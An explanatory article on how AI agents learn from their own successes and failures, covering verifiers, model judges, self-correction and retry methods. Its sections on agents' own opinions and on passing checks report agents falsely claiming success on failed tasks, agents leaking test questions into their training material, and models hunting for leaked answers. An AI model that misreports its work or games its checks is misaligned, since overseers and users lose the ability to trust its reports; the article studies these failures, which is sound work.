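# How AI agents learn from their own successes and failures, and where that learning stops

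## What it means for an agent to improve itself

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions over many steps towards a goal. A language model takes in text and produces text, so it acts by writing commands, such as an instruction to open a file or run a program. The software carries out each command and returns the result to the model as more text, and the model then writes the next command, until the task ends. Coding agents, which edit and run programs for a user, work this way, as do agents that browse the web or play games.

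A self-improving agent behaves differently on later tasks because of how its earlier work turned out. The difference may come from a note in a file, a new tool, an edit to the agent's own code or a round of retraining. One reason to build such agents, as *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out, is that people still do most of the work of finding an agent's faults and redesigning it, so expert time and budgets limit how fast agents get better. *Position* (2026) argues that agents should adapt in use because no finite set of training data can anticipate every case or every later change in the software they work with. Its claim that unchanging models "inevitably degrade or fail" is too strong, since developers do update the surrounding software by hand.

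### Why a frozen model starts each task afresh

A language model's weights are the numbers that training sets. Developers normally leave them fixed while people use the model, and a model with fixed weights is called frozen. Apart from some randomness in word choice, a frozen model's output depends only on its weights and its context, the text it can read while working on the current task. When a new context starts, nothing from the old one has any effect unless it was saved.

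This is easy to miss in a chat, where the model seems to remember what the user wrote ten minutes ago. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, explains that the service is "stateless", meaning that the programmer's software sends the whole conversation again with every request. A newer option, still in beta, keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers, but each conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

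Claude Code, the company's coding agent, likewise begins each session with an empty context. According to Anthropic, two kinds of text file carry knowledge across sessions: instructions that the user writes in a file named CLAUDE.md, and notes that Claude writes for itself. The software loads both at the start of a session, though it loads only the opening part of Claude's index of notes if the index is long. This gives the model more information to work from without changing its weights.

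Better tools and notes can greatly improve an agent's performance even when its underlying model stays fixed. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen models on chess, Go, Hex and the dungeon game NetHack, with a fresh context for every game. Only a store of Python tools, written strategies and notes carried over between rounds, and the same model revised that store after studying its games. In the harder of two chess settings, Claude Fable 5's score on games it never got to study rose from 37.5% at the start to an average of 73.3% over the last five of 21 checkpoints. Given the same opportunities, several other models stayed at about their starting level, and a few got worse.

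### The definition

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey from July 2026, describe an agent at time *t* as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$$

Here θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, which is everything in the agent outside the weights. The scaffold has four parts: the instructions, the memory (including the rules for what goes in and what comes out), the tools, and the control code that decides, for example, which step runs next or which actions need permission. Many authors say "harness" instead of scaffold. Self-improvement is a lasting change to the weights or the scaffold that the agent's own activity brings about. In symbols:

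$$A_{t+1} = U\big(A_{1:t},\; E(\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t};\, \Sigma_t, C_t)\big)$$

In the formula, π is the agent's behaviour, which the weights and the scaffold produce jointly, and *C* is the set of tasks or conversations it faces. Running the agent on *C* yields *E*, a signal to learn from, which can be a record of what happened, a score, a critique or a proposed edit. The scaffold appears separately inside *E* because the agent may also inspect its own instructions and tools while it produces the signal. The update procedure *U* then uses the signal, the current version of the agent and all earlier versions to produce the next one. Keeping the earlier versions makes it possible to go back to one if a change turns out badly.

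The record of what happened during an attempt is called a trajectory. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) represents it as a sequence of observations and actions, (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …), showing what the agent saw, what it did, and what it saw next. The trajectory comes with feedback on how the attempt went.

While it works, an agent accumulates plans, intermediate results and conversation history, all of which affect what it does next. The software usually discards this temporary state when the task ends, so Ren and colleagues deliberately leave it out of the pair and do not count changes to it as self-improvement.

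Changes to the scaffold are usually fast and easy to reverse, and a person can read them. Changing the weights takes longer and costs more, but it can alter the model's behaviour across all its tasks.

The formula does not require version *t*+1 to be better than version *t*. Some authors add that requirement. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), on agents with bodies such as robots, sets two standards. The basic one requires the agent to keep and reuse its changes over repeated cycles. The stricter one also requires each change to pass a test of whether it improves later performance. In the game experiments, Singh and colleagues checked each revision for correct form and working code before it took effect, but these checks could not guarantee better play. Claude Opus 5 improved a good deal at Go on a small five-by-five board, but its score fell sharply at the last checkpoint because of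 an error in making a tool.

### The improvement loop

Learning from outcomes takes five steps, together called the improvement loop: attempt the task, judge the result, diagnose what caused it, write a change, and approve and keep the change. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to raise the time limit on an online shop's payment requests from 10 seconds to 30. Two files in the project mention the limit, `config/default.yaml` and `deploy/production.yaml`, and the live shop uses the value in `deploy/production.yaml`.

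1. Attempt: the agent searches the project, finds the limit in `config/default.yaml`, changes 10 to 30 and reports that the job is complete.
2. Judge: an automatic test starts the shop with its live settings and still measures 10 seconds, so the attempt counts as a failure.
3. Diagnose: the agent goes back over its trajectory, reads the code that loads the settings, and finds that it edited the wrong file.
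4. Write a change: the agent drafts a rule, "Payment settings for the live shop are in `deploy/production.yaml`, which overrides `config/default.yaml`."
5. Approve and keep: the user reads the rule and accepts it, or an automatic check does so after a second run with the rule in place. The software saves it in a file that loads at the start of every session.

A week later someone asks for a different payment setting. The agent starts with an empty context, reads the rule and opens the right file.

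Each step can fail separately. If the test had used the default settings, the agent would have passed and learned nothing. If the agent had blamed its failure on an unreliable test, it might have stored a rule to ignore that test, and the bad rule would have lasted as long as a good one. An agent can also store a sound rule and then fail to apply it. When Singh and colleagues traced their agents' mistakes, they found that the models that gained little often failed to use relevant tools and notes they had already saved.

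Papers divide the loop differently. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* uses four stages (diagnose, propose, evaluate, integrate) and treats the agent's performance and the feedback on it as inputs to the diagnosis. Counting the attempt and the judgement of it as steps too makes it easier to see where a given system fails.

Real products also differ over what is worth keeping. One of Anthropic's sample instructions for CLAUDE.md, "API handlers live in src/api/handlers/", has the same form as the rule about the payment settings. Yet the notes that Claude writes on its own leave out file paths and debugging fixes, because Claude can work those out from the code. In Claude Code, the rule would probably get into CLAUDE.md because the user typed it or asked Claude to add it, which Anthropic suggests doing when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. This caution is defensible because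 a stored path goes out of date when someone moves the file, and long instruction files make the model less likely to follow what is in them. Even a short, correct rule is only text in the context, so the model may not follow it.

### Four cases

A retry inside one conversation is useful, but it is not self-improvement. Suppose the agent sees a failed test, edits `deploy/production.yaml` and passes. Only the temporary state has changed, so the agent will start the next session knowing no more than it did at the start of this one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement by what changes, whatever the source of the criticism. The corrected settings file remains after the conversation, but it belongs to the shop, and the agent is the same as before.

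A saved user preference counts as self-improvement, at least when the agent saves it. If a user mentions preferring one package manager to another and the agent writes that down, the agent's own conversation has led to a lasting change in its memory. This is a thin kind of improvement when the user simply states the preference, because there is no success or failure to learn from. When the user is correcting a bad result, the agent does learn from an outcome, with the user as judge. If the user types the same line into the file personally, the agent ends up with identical instructions but has not improved itself, because the change did not come from its own activity. Inspecting the finished agent may therefore not show whether it improved itself.

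An agent does not improve itself when a developer reads its logs and rewrites its instructions. Its trajectories supply the evidence, but a person does the judging, diagnosing, writing and approving. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* ranks this as manual improvement, the lowest of five levels. It calls the next level, in which an agent drafts changes for people to check and apply, only a "precursor" to self-improvement. By that standard, the payment rule would not count as self-improvement if the user had to approve it and put it in place. Gao and colleagues do not set so strict a threshold, because evolution without any human intervention is still an aspiration. Their approach seems wiser, since a strict threshold would exclude much of what agents in use today do.

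The hardest case to classify is a laboratory that trains its next model on the trajectories of its current agent. Ren and colleagues count this as self-improvement if the agent's own behaviour produced the data, even though a separate training procedure changes the weights. Gao and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the updates must come from experience and address the agent's own limitations, the effect must persist, and the system must have some means of starting its own learning. They contrast this with pipelines in which engineers select the data and schedule the training, and they exclude standard distillation, where one model learns from another's output without regard to its own history. A laboratory that collects its agent's runs, keeps the ones that passed their tests and trains a successor on them therefore meets the first definition, but it meets the second only to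 the extent that the system itself chose what to practise. The broader definition is more useful for weighing evidence, as long as one also says which steps people carried out.

### Learning from outcomes and recursive self-improvement

Unlike these cases, recursive self-improvement requires the agent to get better at improving. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". It traces the present form of the concept to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007, where it means improvement in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance on tasks.

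*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses a robot learning to grasp to distinguish ordinary learning from recursive learning. If the robot holds objects more and more securely but the procedure that turns its practice into better control stays the same, the learning is ordinary, however long it continues. It becomes recursive when the system also revises that procedure and uses the revised version for later learning. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the defining question is likewise whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

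The payment rule only tells the agent where to look and does not change how it diagnoses later failures. The advice "after a failed test, check which file the running program reads before writing a rule" would change that, even if the agent stored it in the same file as the payment rule. So where a change is stored does not determine whether it affects how the agent learns, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* makes the same point about weights, memory and code. To show that such a change was an improvement, one would have to show that the lessons the agent wrote afterwards were better than those it would have written without it.

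There is some evidence of this, within limits. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, conclude from a survey of the field that systems can keep useful changes and, in restricted settings, improve the way they produce later ones. Existing studies do not yet establish self-improvement that reliably accelerates. (Evidence that AI tools speed up research led by people bears on a different claim.)

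### Earlier history

Programs that learned from their own results existed long before language models. In 1959 Arthur Samuel reported a checkers program for an IBM 704 computer that could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine play, to beat the person who wrote it. One of its methods was to save the positions it met along with their scores, so that a later search that reached a saved position in effect looked further ahead. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He also fixed the learning procedure and the principle that having more pieces is good. He noted that if this principle were reversed, the program would only learn to lose its pieces more skilfully. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* described a program that could also rewrite its heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. It designed fleets that won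 a tournament of a space-combat game, but Lenat went through the results after each night's run, discarded the heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win. The program needed this supervision. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg recount that one heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other useful ones, which would have led the program to use it more often. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design, relies on mathematical proof instead of human judgment. As Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, describe it, the machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward.

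## Telling success from failure

An agent can learn from an outcome only after something, called the verifier, has judged whether the outcome was good. In the payment example, the verifier was the automatic test. Verifiers sometimes accept failed attempts, which the agent may then save as examples to follow. They also sometimes reject successful ones, which may lead the agent to look for a fault that does not exist.

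### Where verdicts come from

Agents can find out whether they succeeded from formal proof checks, software tests, the state of the environment, users, other models and their own assessment, listed here roughly from most to least reliable. The order has exceptions, since a careful user is more reliable than a badly written test.

A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows by fixed rules. Unless the checker has a bug, a wrong proof does not pass. The checker cannot test whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose someone wants a sorting program but formally requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and an agent could prove it. Proof checks exist in mathematics and in software with formally written requirements. Hardly any change to an agent comes with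 a proof that it will help, which is a large part of why Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has remained a theoretical design.

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. They exist for most serious programming work, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and they can be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems from a well-known set of 500 programming tasks. Experienced engineers found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. The auditors had picked problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, so the rate across all 500 is presumably lower. In a similar audit of another set, OpenAI explains that developers often write such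 tests to check one specific change rather than to define what any correct solution must do.

Passing the tests does not make a solution good either. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed, even after adjusting for inconsistency among the maintainers. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike a human programmer, had no chance to revise their work after a review.

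Outside programming, a checker can often inspect the results of the agent's actions. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) gave agents jobs in the business software of an invented company, then compared the company's database with the correct end state. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. A hidden checker looked at the final position of the objects in 21 of the 25 tasks, and at whether a required event had happened along the way in the other four. It is hard for an agent to pass such checks just by claiming success, but they cover only what the checker inspects. An agent that books the right flight and also emails the wrong customer passes a check of the booking. Fixed rules can be too strict here as well. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared them with expert verdicts on web agents and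 found that the rules rejected many valid runs.

Users can react to any kind of work, and they know what they wanted. But they see only part of what the agent did, and users who say nothing may be satisfied or may not have looked. In the payment example, a user who opened the file the agent had edited would have seen the number 30 and been satisfied. Careful human judgement is also slow. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 1,019 runs by agents that operate computers and phones. Three people judged each run, and senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The work took about 800 hours, or some 47 minutes per run, and trained annotators still mistook some failed runs for successes at first.

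### Models as judges

A model can judge any attempt that leaves a readable record, so developers use one when no test exists and people are too slow. Sun and colleagues used their human verdicts to grade 27 such judges. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 91.1% of the successful runs and rejected 88.9% of the failed ones. The small open model Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly all the successful runs but also more than half of the failed ones.

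Across all 27 judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, probably because the judges relied on the agent's own account of its work. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written thoughts and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw altered only 5–7% of verdicts, no more than changed when the same judge ran twice on the same input. Judges therefore tend to miss failed runs that end with a confident claim of success. On 284 especially deceptive or confusing runs, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time, and a judge that rejected every run would have done as well. A majority vote among the three best judges added only about one point, because they tended to be wrong about the same runs.

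Judges can also be too strict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) had language models judge 292 web-agent runs and found that 77–89% of the runs they accepted were true successes, but that they accepted only 35–65% of all true successes. Explicit criteria seem to help a good deal. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a model judge that worked through a written list of requirements agreed with human annotators on 97% of verdicts about phone tasks. An error rate measured on one kind of task may therefore not hold for another.

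### The agent's own opinion

The easiest judge to use is the model that did the work, but it may be too lenient on its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had produced each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the other models' errors, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. This is probably because a model finds the same mistake plausible both when answering and when checking.

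Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked a fresh copy of each model to estimate whether finished code for 100 programming tasks was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex put the chance of success at 73% on average, when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. The models were also overconfident about each other's code, so preference for their own work did not explain the error. Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates. GPT lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad code, so it got no better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for bad code, although the sample was too small to be sure.

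Newer models do better, though unevenly. Lyu and colleagues compared agents' claims about the robot tasks with the results of the hidden check. GPT-6 Astra claimed success on 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so on 13 of 38 in one scaffold and 11 of 41 in another. These figures somewhat understate how prone Claude is to false claims of success, because many of its failed attempts hit a limit before it could make any claim. When it did make a claim about a failed attempt, it claimed success almost half the time.

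Agents can also misjudge their progress during a task. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models report on their own progress through household tasks in simulated homes. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and often failed to notice when something they had already achieved came undone. Their stated confidence was still somewhat informative, so an agent's opinion can help decide which attempts someone should check, even where it is too unreliable to determine whether an attempt succeeded.

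### What a noisy judge does to the record

Even a fairly good judge can let many failures into an agent's memory as successes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of its tasks, and its judge accepts 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 27 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures. The agent stores these 41 attempts as successes, but about 34% of them are failures.

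If the agent succeeds on only 10% of tasks, the same judge accepts 9 successes and 18 failures, so two thirds of the stored "successes" are failures. The judge is no worse than before, but it now has many more failures to get wrong. In general, with a success rate *p*, a share *a* of successes accepted and a share *b* of failures accepted, the contaminated share is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

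The judge in this example is realistic. The open model Kimi K2.5 accepted 95.5% of successes and 20.8% of failures in the tests by Sun and colleagues, which leads to nearly the same result. Putting the rates of their most accurate and least accurate judges into the formula gives the range:

| Judge | Agent succeeds on 50% | On 30% | On 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% of stored successes are failures | 22% | 52% |
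| Judge in the example | 18% | 34% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 35% | 56% | 83% |

The record is therefore worst on the tasks that the agent mostly fails, where it has the most to learn. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, a judge that accepts 90% of successes could accept only about 1% of failures to keep failures down to 10% of the attempts it accepts. It can be worth using a much stricter judge to reach that level, even if it rejects many real successes. When success is rare, a judge's verdicts of failure are much more reliable than its verdicts of success. At the 10% success rate, the judge in the example rejects 73 attempts, and only one of them was a success.

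The same problem appears when agents grade themselves. If the agents in the robot experiment had saved every attempt they claimed as a success, GPT-6 Astra would have saved 57 attempts, including 3 failures (5%). Claude Opus 5, in the scaffold Lyu and colleagues built, would have saved 49, including 13 failures (27%).

### The gap between generating and verifying

A contaminated record can still be better than no selection at all. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much better. They have a model produce many answers, use a verifier to pick out the ones it rates highly, and compare the quality of the selected answers with that of the full set:

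$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here *f* is the model that produces the answers and *g* is the verifier. *J*(*f*) is the average true quality of the answers, such as the share that are correct. The verifier's score for each answer is û, and *w* turns that score into a weight, which can simply be 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". If the agent in the 30% example faces equally hard tasks, selection raises the share of successes from 30% to 66%, so the gap is 36 points. A judge that accepted attempts at random would have a gap of zero.

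In self-training, one model plays both parts. It judges its own answers, then trains on the ones it approved of. The improvement in one round is at least

$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \;\geq\; \mathrm{gap}(f_t, f_t) - \varepsilon$$

where ε is whatever the training loses in trying to reproduce the selected answers. People often sum this up by saying that self-training helps only if a model judges answers better than it produces them. That is a fair rule of thumb, but the exact condition does not compare two accuracy scores. What matters is whether the model's verdicts pick out its better answers more often than chance would. A model that is right 95% of the time may have no gap if it cannot spot the other 5%.

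The gap varied greatly by task. On factual questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and selecting by its own verdicts changed this by less than one point. A model that has not learned a fact has little to check its answer against. On small Sudoku puzzles the same model solved 8.8% outright, and selection added 17 points. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, even though checking a finished Sudoku is much easier than solving one. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on school mathematics problems, the gap nearly disappeared within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models failed to identify unusual answers as correct. The figures are dated, because these models came from 2023 and 2024 and lacked the training in long reasoning that is now usual. The explanation for the plateau is more likely to still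 apply, because a model that relies only on its own verdicts gets no new information from outside.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

A model that reviews and revises its own answer relies on the same ability to judge. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models answer a question, criticise their answer and answer again. GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Earlier papers had reported gains, but Huang and colleagues showed that some of these came from using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. The models could produce better answers but could not tell which answers needed changing, so they changed some correct answers to wrong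 ones.

That result no longer holds as a general rule. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and found that, taken together, they improved on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic puzzles in which the model must assign true or false to each variable to make a formula true. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. On them, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13% on some other benchmarks. In a word-association game with no clearly correct answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first choice in about 99% of turns and did slightly worse.

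Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, gained little on most tasks. On a set of expert-level exam questions, its score rose from 34.2% to 35.4%, which could be chance. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model may already correct itself before it gives its first answer. This is plausible, because reasoning models write out their work at length and often check parts of it as they go. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training small models to verify solutions made them much better at judging their own work and that of other models. However, *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that when small models corrected themselves, reasoning beyond a certain length was associated with lower accuracy.

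### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent that learns from verdicts learns to produce whatever the verifier accepts. If a shortcut passes, the agent keeps it as it would a real solution. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. The agent doesn't have to intend to cheat, because keeping whatever passes is enough to make the shortcut more common.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) describes a kind of rule-breaking that looks much like a working improvement loop. Some agents ran a test, read which questions had gone wrong, wrote training examples to cover those questions, and ran the test again. This leaked the test questions into the training material, so a higher score would show only that the model had practised for those questions. Of 24 rule violations by two of the models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 22 took this form. How often agents broke the rules depended a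 lot on the opportunity. An automatic check flagged most runs on a benchmark for calling software tools, while no agent broke the rules on a mathematics competition.

Models may keep looking for leaked answers even when there are none to find. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned to do this during training, in environments where such searches had worked.

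### Late and missing outcomes

Agents often finish ordinary work without clear evidence of whether they succeeded. In the experiments with business software, a wrong field name produced an error message at once, but a wrong business decision usually produced none. One task required the agent to order only from American suppliers. Instead of looking up each supplier's country, the agent picked those with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, and the code ran without errors. The agents, which ran on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues could tell the difference because they had worked out the correct result in advance, which a real company cannot do for every order. A company might not discover the mistake until an audit months later, if at all.

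Delay also makes outcomes harder to interpret. If an agent orders 500 office chairs in March, nobody knows until summer whether that was too many. By then the agent has started many new contexts, so the software must have saved a record of the decision and be able to connect it with the sales figures. Prices and demand will have changed too, and a sensible order may have turned out badly through bad luck. Nobody will see what would have happened if the agent had ordered 200. Developers can let the agent learn from earlier signs, such as whether the order kept to the budget and the company's purchasing rules, but an order can meet those conditions and still be too large.

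## Correcting course during a task and after a failed attempt

Suppose an agent is booking a flight and the airline's website rejects the date. The agent can read the error message and enter the date in a different format. If the whole booking fails, it can start again with a note about what went wrong. It can also save a rule for other bookings, such as "this site expects the month before the day".

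A retry can work even if the agent has misunderstood the problem, because the website will still accept or reject the new date. But a rule for other tasks needs a correct diagnosis. If the site had rejected the original date because it was in the past, the rule about months and days would be wrong, and the agent would apply it to every later booking.

### Adapting within an attempt

The clearest evidence that agents can adapt during a task comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The agent gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to work out the rules by acting and watching what changes. An easy first level introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels build on them.

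The score for each level compares the number of actions the agent took, *a*, with the number a middling human player needed, *h*:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Solving a level by trying everything therefore earns very little. Playing better than the human earns a small, capped bonus. In March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Ten people had tried each game, and at least two had finished it without having seen it before.

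By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup the model carries forward only the notes it writes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. In the adapted setup, OpenAI's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the older parts of a long conversation. At its highest reasoning setting in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

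In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that no model had scored 100% before.

Each model has the same weights in both setups, so the gap comes from how much of its earlier work it can still access. A low score can therefore result from lost working notes rather than an inability to adapt. The gap was even wider when GPT-6 Astra ran at a low reasoning setting, 17.5% against 98.0%.

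OpenAI's adapted setup manages the model's context and supplies no strategies, so it doesn't give the model hints about the games. Such hints can matter a great deal. ARC Prize found that a scaffold built around a few of the public games took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, though it left the model at 0% on another. Training is harder to rule out as an explanation. ARC Prize believes that developers had trained their models on many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks, perhaps by accident. If newer models were trained on similar games, some of their skill at exploring comes from that training, but they would still have to discover the rules of each private game while playing it.

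None of this requires the software to keep the agent's notes or reasoning after a game ends. The score counts only the first encounter with each game. The designers also made the games unlike one another, partly by checking that no short program could solve two of them. An agent could therefore get a perfect score and still have to work out the same game again the next day.

The games also suit this kind of adaptation unusually well because their rules never change and the agent sees the updated grid immediately after each action. An agent that orders office chairs in March, by contrast, doesn't see the result until summer.

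### Retrying with a written reflection

The best-known method for learning from a failed attempt comes from Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*. It works as follows:

1. A language model attempts the task, and the software keeps the trajectory.
2. An evaluator judges the result. It may be a fixed rule, a set of tests, a comparison with the correct answer or another copy of the model.
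3. If the attempt failed, a model reads the trajectory, the verdict and any earlier reflections. It then writes a short text about what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The software adds this reflection to a memory that usually holds between one and three of them.
5. The software resets the environment to its starting state, and the model tries again with the reflections in its context.

The cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the software stops it.

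Shinn and colleagues tested this on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. The evaluator was a simple rule that called for a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of retries, the agent completed 130 of the tasks. A comparison agent that retried without writing reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points behind, so the reflections helped beyond the extra attempts.

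The comparison agent often acted for many steps as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. Reflections removed nearly all such cases. This kind of failure suits reflection because the mistake is quite easy to find in the trajectory.

On 100 questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, the method improved accuracy by 20 points. Shinn and colleagues also tested whether a record of the last attempt was enough, and found that adding a reflection gave 8 points more than adding the record alone. However, the evaluator decided whether the agent should try again by comparing its answer with the correct one. Huang and colleagues found that some early reports of successful self-correction relied on the same help, which an agent at work seldom has. For programming, the model wrote its own tests instead, and it solved 91% of a set of short Python problems, compared with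 80% for GPT-4 without the method. These scores are out of date because the models are more than three years old.

Repair means succeeding on a retry of a task that the agent failed before. A reflection lasts beyond the attempt that produced it, whereas notes in an ARC-AGI-3 game only need to last through the attempt. But a reflection such as "the spatula is in the second drawer, not the first" helps the agent repair one task and doesn't help it in any other kitchen.

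### When there is no second attempt

Reflexion depends on the reset in its last step. In the simulated house, the software puts the spatula back in its drawer. Suppose instead that an agent emails 4,000 customers the wrong price for a product. It may write an excellent reflection, but it cannot return to the point before it sent the email. Customers have read it, some have placed orders, and the job is now to apologise and decide which orders to honour. The same problem arises when an agent pays the wrong account or deletes records that have no backup.

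Coding agents can recover from failure more easily because programmers keep earlier versions of their files. An agent can discard a bad change and start again if nobody has released it yet. A company can also let an agent practice on a copy of its systems, although the copy won't include real customers. Where neither is possible, the agent can't try again to check whether it drew the right conclusion from its failure.

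### Finding the step that went wrong

Suppose a manager asks an agent how much a firm's Spanish branch sold last year, in dollars. At step 2 the agent misspells the firm's name in a search, then notices the mistake and corrects it. At step 5 it opens the report for the wrong year. It then finds the right table in that report and adds up the right rows. At step 14 it converts the total from euros to dollars at an outdated rate, and its answer is wrong.

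Steps 6 to 13 look sound because each makes sense given the report the agent had opened. Correcting only the exchange rate or only the year would leave the answer wrong. A reader who stopped after finding the exchange rate mistake would write a lesson that was true but insufficient. Real trajectories are often much longer. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or hundreds of steps in which one early decision leads to the failure.

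Researchers call the search for that decision failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the error to look for:

$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1 \iff Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{ and } \ Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

Here τ is the trajectory, and *Z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the same trajectory with agent *i*'s error at step *t* replaced by a correct action, the earlier steps unchanged, and the later steps adjusted so that they are correct too. The error is decisive if these changes turn the failure into a success. When several errors qualify, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest.

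In the sales example, opening the wrong report is the decisive mistake. The exchange rate error is not decisive, since correcting it would leave the wrong year in place. Taken literally, though, the formula makes the misspelling at step 2 decisive, because correcting that and everything after it would also lead to success. This is wrong because the agent had already recovered from the misspelling. Using the formula therefore requires a person to decide which mistakes mattered.

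Zhang and colleagues had three experts make such decisions for 184 failures and published the results as the Who&When benchmark. The failures came from 127 systems in which several agents share a task. For example, one agent might plan while another browses the web. An algorithm assembled all but one of these systems, and their logs had at most 10 steps. People designed the other system, whose logs had up to 130 steps. The experts spent about 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15–30% of their decisions and settled those by discussion.

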